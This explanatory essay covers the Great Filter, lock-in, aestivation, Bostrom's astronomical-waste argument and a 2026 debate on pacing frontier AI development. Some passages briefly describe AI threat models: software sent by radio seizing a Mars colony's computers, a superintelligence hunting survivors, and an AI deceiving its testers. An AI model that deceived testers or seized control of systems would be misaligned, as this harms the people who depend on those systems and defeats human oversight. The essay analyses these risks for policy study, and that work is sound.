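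A perfectly preserved constitution may still not cover every situation. The founders might have promised every adult a vote without considering whether a thousand copies of one adult should have a thousand votes. The original AI could answer, but it would be making a new decision, and each such decision could move the society further from what its founders wanted. A ban on change would avoid this problem but leave the society unable to respond to events.

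Some threats would come from outside. If the grabby aliens model is right, our descendants might meet another expanding civilisation within two billion years. A regime with no rival at home could still lose a war to that civilisation, or have to change to win one. This limits how confident anyone can be that a regime would last for trillions of years.

The greatest obstacle to a stable state may be reaching it. *What is lock in* cites Riedel's definition, under which values are locked in if an AGI singleton exists and its values are stable. The main dispute is then whether both conditions would ever hold at once. Rivals would have strong reasons to fight before anyone's power became permanent, and several might acquire the technology at about the same time. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* lists, among the weakest parts of the blog's own case, the earlier claim that AI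 could make societies stable for billions of years.

So the technical argument for a stable state is stronger than the political one. Machines can store and check information with very high accuracy, and nothing in physics seems to rule out institutions that use this accuracy to preserve their aims for a very long time. It is far less certain that many species would build such institutions.

### Withdrawal from the stars

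Some writers expect mature civilisations to settle into a way of life that outsiders would not notice. In the transcension hypothesis, they turn inward and move into dense computers, partly for their speed. A signal crosses a computer one metre wide in about three billionths of a second but takes years to reach another star. Other stars would therefore seem extremely remote to a mind that thought millions of times faster than ours.

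Such a mind would still need energy. Hanson points out that even people absorbed in virtual reality would probably want more matter and energy to build better computers, and they could send machines to fetch them. He does describe one way that physics might stop civilisations from spreading. If it were easy to create new universes with unlimited resources, but doing so always set off an explosion that destroyed any colonists nearby, every civilisation that tried it would vanish from view. There is no evidence that this is possible.

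The aestivation hypothesis, which Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed in 2017, has civilisations sleep until the universe is colder. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy,

E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. The universe is cooling as it expands. By waiting for an extremely distant future, a civilisation might perform up to about 10^30 times as many such operations with the same energy.

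Charles Bennett, Hanson and Riedel replied in 2019 that the argument for sleeping rests on the assumption that a computer can discard its disorder only into the cold background of space. The present universe contains many other systems that could absorb it, and a civilisation would gain nothing by waiting to use them. This removes most of the reason to sleep. Even a civilisation that planned to sleep would have a motive to act beforehand, because stars are burning fuel that it would want later, and a rival might take the rest.

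Dick suggests a milder form of withdrawal, in which postbiological minds would rather study young species than talk to them. That preference could explain why we receive no messages, but not why we see no colonies.

All these ideas have to hold for nearly every civilisation, and for nearly every group within each one. Hanson argues that even if some event left a society with little wish to expand, selection would bring the wish back as long as members could still differ. Lock-in could prevent this by suppressing the differences, but it would also preserve whatever aims each civilisation had when lock-in began. There is no obvious reason why a million separate founders would all have chosen to stay at home, so lock-in makes withdrawal more durable in any one place without making it more common. The same is true of the quiet expansion that Ivliev expects.

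### When the stable state is the catastrophe

A tyranny that nobody can overthrow is stable in almost every sense, but it is also an existential catastrophe. It survives, its aims do not change, and its subjects may be fully conscious of their condition. MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become world dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator who never had to answer critics would be less likely to improve.

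Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that even a world of abundance without tyranny could be a moral catastrophe, because only a narrow range of futures would be truly good. For example, an early mistake about which minds can suffer could affect trillions of beings. Locking in the values of any one period would preserve such mistakes along with that period's achievements.

Good states may be harder to keep than bad ones. A society can discover its errors only if it lets people argue, experiment and replace their leaders, but each of these freedoms also gives someone a chance to seize control. Suppose an open society has a one in 10,000 chance per year of becoming a tyranny, and a tyranny has a one in ten million chance per year of becoming an open society. On average, the civilisation would be open for 10,000 years and then unfree for ten million. Over a long enough period,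 it would spend about 99.9 per cent of its time under tyranny, even if it began free and never suffered a disaster that threatened its survival.

The same arithmetic applies across species. Even if most survivors started in good conditions, the oldest civilisations would mostly be in bad ones if good conditions were easier to leave. A civilisation's long survival is therefore no sign that it has gained the wisdom Sagan hoped survivors would gain.

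An intermediate arrangement might do better, in which a singleton enforces only a few rules, such as a ban on conquest and on depriving others of their freedom, and leaves everything else open. Bostrom thinks a singleton could be this minimal, intervening only when some development threatened its basic laws. Two powers could also use AI to enforce a treaty for a limited time, which MacAskill thinks could benefit both by sparing them a war. Either arrangement would need an enforcer strong enough to stop anyone from breaking the rules, and that enforcer would be the most dangerous thing in the civilisation if its aims were wrong.

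## What the argument implies for reducing existential risk

Some philosophers think that preventing existential catastrophe should come before almost any other goal. Their case does not depend on the lack of evidence for alien civilizations. Someone who believes in a late filter will think the danger is greater, but also that efforts to avoid it are less likely to succeed, so it isn't obvious that they should try harder.

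### Why survival might come first

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began by estimating how many possible lives are lost by delaying the settlement of other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10^13 stars. He cites an estimate that a computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations per second, while a human brain performs about 10^17 or fewer. The supercluster could therefore run at least 10^38 human minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10^38 possible lives, or about 10^29 per second. If minds cannot run on computers and each star supports only ten billion biological people, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives per second.

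Bostrom argues that a utilitarian who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible should give priority to reducing existential risk over advancing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what they could support, whereas an existential catastrophe wastes all of it. He calculates that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, which is one per cent of a billion years.

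Bostrom calls the resulting rule of thumb "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he argues that such risks need deliberate attention because people cannot learn from a disaster that leaves no survivors, as they learned through long experience to cope with wild animals, poisonous foods and car accidents.

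The figure of ten million years depends on the assumption that a civilisation that survives the present danger will go on surviving, which Thorstad doubts. It also depends on counting the absence of possible future people as a loss. Bostrom considers a utilitarian who instead thinks extinction is bad only because of its effect on people who actually live. If none of them will live to see the stars settled, this utilitarian ranks preventing extinction alongside ending poverty and disease, as very important but not overriding. If some of them might, they have a great deal to gain from avoiding extinction, but also from technology that arrives before they die of old age.

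About 60 million people die each year, so if a technology that could have saved them all arrives a year late, 60 million more people die. With eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. On this view, a rough calculation suggests that reducing the risk by one point would justify a delay of about 16 months.

### What a late filter would change

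Hanson wrote that the more of the filter lies ahead of humanity, the more carefully people should try to avoid disaster. But the value of an effort depends on how much it improves the chance of success, and a greater danger may be harder to reduce.

Suppose a programme of precautions would raise humanity's chance of a long, expanding future from 80 to 82 per cent if the filter is early, and would double the chance if the filter is late. If the filter is late and a million civilisations have already reached our stage, the chance without the programme can be no more than about three in a million.

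| | Early filter | Late filter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without the programme | 80% | 0.0003% |
| Chance of success with the programme | 82% | 0.0006% |
| Gain, in percentage points | 2 | 0.0003 |

The programme is worth almost 7,000 times as much if the filter is early. Someone who gives a late filter a 20 per cent chance should put the overall chance of failure at 36 per cent instead of 20, but should expect the programme to gain 1.6 percentage points instead of 2. Almost all of that gain comes from the possibility that the filter is early, so they should choose precautions largely as if the filter were early.

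It is doubtful that the programme could also add two percentage points under a late filter. If one in a hundred of those million civilisations had made a similar effort with similar results, about 200 of them would have expanded because of it.

This calculation counts only the distant future. Someone who postponed a fatal plague by a century would let billions of people live out their lives, even if nothing could ultimately prevent it. A late filter that merely keeps civilisations from spreading through space doesn't threaten anyone's life.

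*Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News*, a reply to Bostrom on LessWrong, disputes that a late filter would be worse than an early one. It imagines a button that makes the filter late, and concludes that pressing it would be right. One reason to agree is that, if both filters are equally strong overall, a late one lets many more civilisations reach our stage while the same number go on to expand. That is a reason to prefer a universe with a late filter, but it is of little practical use to a civilisation that has already reached our stage and can affect only what happens next.

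### Strategies that others must have tried

*Future filter fatalism* (Shulman 2012), a post on Overcoming Bias, begins with a story that philosophers call "Death in Damascus". A man meets Death, who tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo that night, and Death finds him there the next day. Whichever city the man chooses, his choice is evidence that Death will find him there.

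Shulman thinks a late filter would put humanity in a similar position. If nearly every civilisation at our stage has failed, many of them presumably saw the danger and did something about it. If humanity has chosen a strategy, that suggests many of them chose it too and failed anyway. Hanson had hoped that knowing about a late filter might improve humanity's chances. But any civilisation with telescopes could notice the silence and reason as he did, so this knowledge cannot have helped many of them.

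*The Great Filter isn't magic either* points out that the civilisations that destroyed themselves presumably thought all was well, so anyone who fears a late filter should be more afraid than the visible evidence seems to justify.

The strength of Shulman's argument depends on how many others have tried the strategy. The table gives the highest chance of expansion per attempt that would still leave an empty sky at least 5 per cent likely, assuming the attempts are independent.

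| Earlier civilisations at our stage | Number that tried the strategy | Highest chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 0.0006% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 5 | 45% |
| 0 | 0 | no limit |

In a Galaxy with a million predecessors, the least promising strategies are the easy and obvious ones, because most of those predecessors would have thought of them. Only a very unusual strategy could have a good chance, but a strategy may be unusual because it is bad. Any civilisation that understood this reasoning would also look for an unusual strategy, and if a million of them each tried a different one, such strategies could work on average only about three times in a million. Shulman accepts that the standard is demanding, since humanity would need strong grounds for thinking that few others had adopted its strategy, or anything as good, perhaps because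 only a bizarre fluke made the strategy possible. Even then, humanity might improve its chances and still be almost certain to fail.

None of this applies if few civilisations came before us. Sandberg and colleagues think there is a good chance that we are alone in the Galaxy, and perhaps in the observable universe. Someone who gives that an even chance should expect the programme in the earlier example to gain about one percentage point instead of two. By Bostrom's estimate, that gain would still be worth a delay of ten million years.

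Even someone who accepts Grace's argument and puts the chance of a late filter at 99.9 per cent should still try to reduce existential risk. The expected gain would be about 0.0023 percentage points, which would justify a delay of some 23,000 years. Most of that gain would come from the one in a thousand chance that the filter is early.

Shulman's argument also applies only weakly to a misaligned AI that would spread, because, as Lewis recognised, such an AI would be visible. We see none, so we have no evidence that other civilisations tried and failed to control one.

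### Defence against things that multiply

Sotos wants civilisations to give priority to defence against threats that copy themselves. Speed matters more against such a threat than against a bomb. If cases of a disease double every five days, responders who start 30 days earlier face one sixty-fourth as many cases. This is a reason to monitor constantly for unfamiliar pathogens and to have vaccine factories ready before an outbreak.

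The argument gives only a weak reason to neglect these defences. They are obvious, so if biotechnology had destroyed a million civilisations, many of those civilisations would have tried them and failed. But biotechnology is a doubtful candidate for the filter, and specialists expect even modest safeguards to reduce the risk of an epidemic considerably.

Bostrom recommends a more general policy, differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. If nearly every possible technology arrives eventually, as his completion conjecture implies, it may be easier to influence the order in which technologies arrive than whether they arrive. Suppose a tool for designing deadly viruses will arrive in 20 years and an adequate defence in 30, with a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in each year between, or about 10 per cent in total. Each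 year that governments speed up the defence or delay the tool cuts that total by about one percentage point.

Slowing all research equally would increase the risk. At half speed, the tool would arrive in 40 years and the defence in 60, so the world would be exposed for 20 years and the risk would be about 18 per cent.

### Rules for AI and settlements on other planets

Garrett recommends that governments quickly regulate AI and that humanity settle other planets. Both policies may be sensible, but his own theory gives little reason to expect them to work. Regulation is among the first remedies any civilisation would consider, so if nearly all civilisations collapse, as he believes, many must have regulated AI and collapsed anyway. The more confident someone is in his explanation of why we have found no signs of other civilisations, the less they should expect from his policies. Someone who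 doubts that explanation can still support the same rules because of the danger AI poses on Earth.

Space settlement also protects far less against AI than against disease. A journey to Mars takes more than six months with present rockets, which is long enough for most infections to cause symptoms before arrival. A self-sufficient colony could also turn ships away. A slow infection without symptoms might still get through.

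An AI could reach a colony on Mars without a ship, because software can be sent by radio. The signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to arrive. A colony that relied on computers connected to Earth's might lose control of them within the hour. It could disconnect them and make its own chips, but a young settlement would not have the industries this requires.

Refuges on Earth would protect against disease more cheaply than a city on Mars. An isolated community with its own food, medicine and power could also be ready many years earlier. It would not protect against a superintelligence that searched for survivors, and a small colony on Mars would not do much better.

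### The 2026 debate on slowing AI

Slowing AI development is the policy that has attracted the most attention in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and more signed it later. They warned that automated research might improve AI faster than anyone could understand or control it. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

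The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they disagreed about whether anyone should. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, a Google employee who signed called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan take a similar position on behalf of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group. They want the United States to prepare now to slow AI, through steps that would have little downside if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

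Competition makes it hard for a company to slow down alone. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that a company that waits risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. In 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. But in 2026 OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that a new model was extremely good at hacking.

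In September, Dario Amodei called for companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, for democratic countries to agree on a pace of AI development, and for coordination with China. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The heads of several rival companies supported him, but the American and Chinese governments were not receptive. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

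On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation:

- Companies must assess the risks of new frontier models.
- Outsiders must test the models and audit the companies.
- Independent evaluators must have roughly the access that employees have.
- A speed limit must prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement.
- Companies must meet safety thresholds before they advance further.

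The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He opposes a full pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would give up great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large companies could absorb the fixed costs but makers of small custom models could not (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough, and has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts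 and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan but objects that Amodei never explains why he believes Anthropic can build such AI safely. He also worries that companies could comply with the rules only formally, because nobody has said how a bad result would stop them.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates of how much time the measures would gain, from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

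| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. All these figures are medians of wide ranges. The estimate for the longer waiting period also generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

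By these estimates, the waiting period would provide about a seventh to two-fifths of the year or two that Amodei wanted. For someone who accepts Bostrom's figures, a five-month delay would be worthwhile even if it reduced existential risk by only one part in 2.4 billion. Someone who counts only actual people would want a reduction of about 0.3 percentage points, if the delay also held back treatments that could have saved everyone who died in the meantime. Neither calculation settles whether to slow down, because doing so could increase the risk.

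Suppose a careful developer has a 90 per cent chance of building superintelligence first, and a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. A careless rival has a 10 per cent chance of building it first, and a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The total risk of catastrophe is 11 per cent. If the careful developer waits and reduces its own risk to 8 per cent, but its rival's chance of being first rises to 40 per cent, the total risk rises to 12.8 per cent. With that reduction, waiting lowers the total risk only if the rival's chance of being first stays below 25 per cent.

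The length of the lead over rivals is therefore crucial. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which such a lead cannot provide. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

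The case for an agreement between countries is stronger than the case for a long pause by one country, because an agreement would reduce the advantage a careless rival gains from another's caution. But an agreement would be harder to achieve and verify. A short pause within a lead of several months risks less than a long one, though it achieves little unless researchers use the time well.

People also disagree about whether alignment is enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. A temporary delay would not address that concern.

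### Estimates that do not use the sky

People who support these policies mostly rely on direct estimates of the risk on Earth. New Space Economy breaks down Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of one in six. The largest parts are one in ten for misaligned AI and one in 30 for engineered pandemics, while nuclear war adds one in 1,000. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 1 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3 per cent and about 0.4 per cent.

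Ord's figures are higher partly because they include catastrophes that people survive, such as a permanent tyranny. All these estimates predate most of the recent progress in AI. Some current warnings are more severe, though less precise. The economist Noah Smith, who published Fist and Khan's essay on his blog, sees a substantial chance that AI will design viruses that kill most people within the next decade or two.

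The silence can raise such an estimate. Suppose someone accepts Ord's one in six as the risk in a world without a deadly late filter, and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that such a filter exists. If the filter would make catastrophe almost certain, the total risk rises from about 17 to 21 per cent. That increase of four percentage points is smaller than the five-point gap between the experts and the forecasters in the tournament. Finding independent life on Mars would make the increase larger, but it would do much less to raise the value of ordinary precautions, because the added risk comes from worlds where such precautions have nearly always failed.

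Direct estimates of risk can also distinguish between dangers and change with policy. A laboratory accident, a successful vaccine trial or an AI that deceives its testers can change these estimates without affecting what astronomers see. Amodei rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. If a late filter had stopped a million civilisations, their choices would have made almost no difference, but if humanity is among the first to reach this stage, nobody has yet shown how much difference such choices can make.
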